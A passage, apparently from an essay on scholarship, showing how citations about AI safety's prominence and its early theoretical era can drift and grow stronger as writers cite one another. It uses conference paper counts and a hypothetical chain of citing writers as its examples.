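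The change may partly reflect how much more prominent AI safety became in those years. Both later sentences are also ambiguous. The writers may have cited the study only for its description of AI safety as an epistemic culture, and the stronger verbs may be their own judgement. But a reader who didn't look up the study would probably assume it had found that AI safety was dominant.

Silva and Oduro also counted papers, using language models to classify 69,290 accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of the papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. AI safety may well dominate discussions of how to evaluate and govern AI even though only about one paper in 16 was about it in 2025.

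These citations concern AI safety's place in AI policy today, and they do not show that the same thing happened to claims about theory before GPT-3. But it could easily happen. One writer might cite Burden and colleagues as saying that "early AI safety research was largely theoretical", leaving out the date. A second might cite the first but change "early" to "before large language models", which moves the end of the period from 2014 to 2020. A third, who knows that MIRI was the best-known group of theorists, might then cite the second and write that agent foundations dominated the field before GPT-3.

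Each of these imaginary writers can cite a published source for their claims. But they all depend on the same chapter, which contains much theory about paperclips and describes a theoretical era that ended in 2014.
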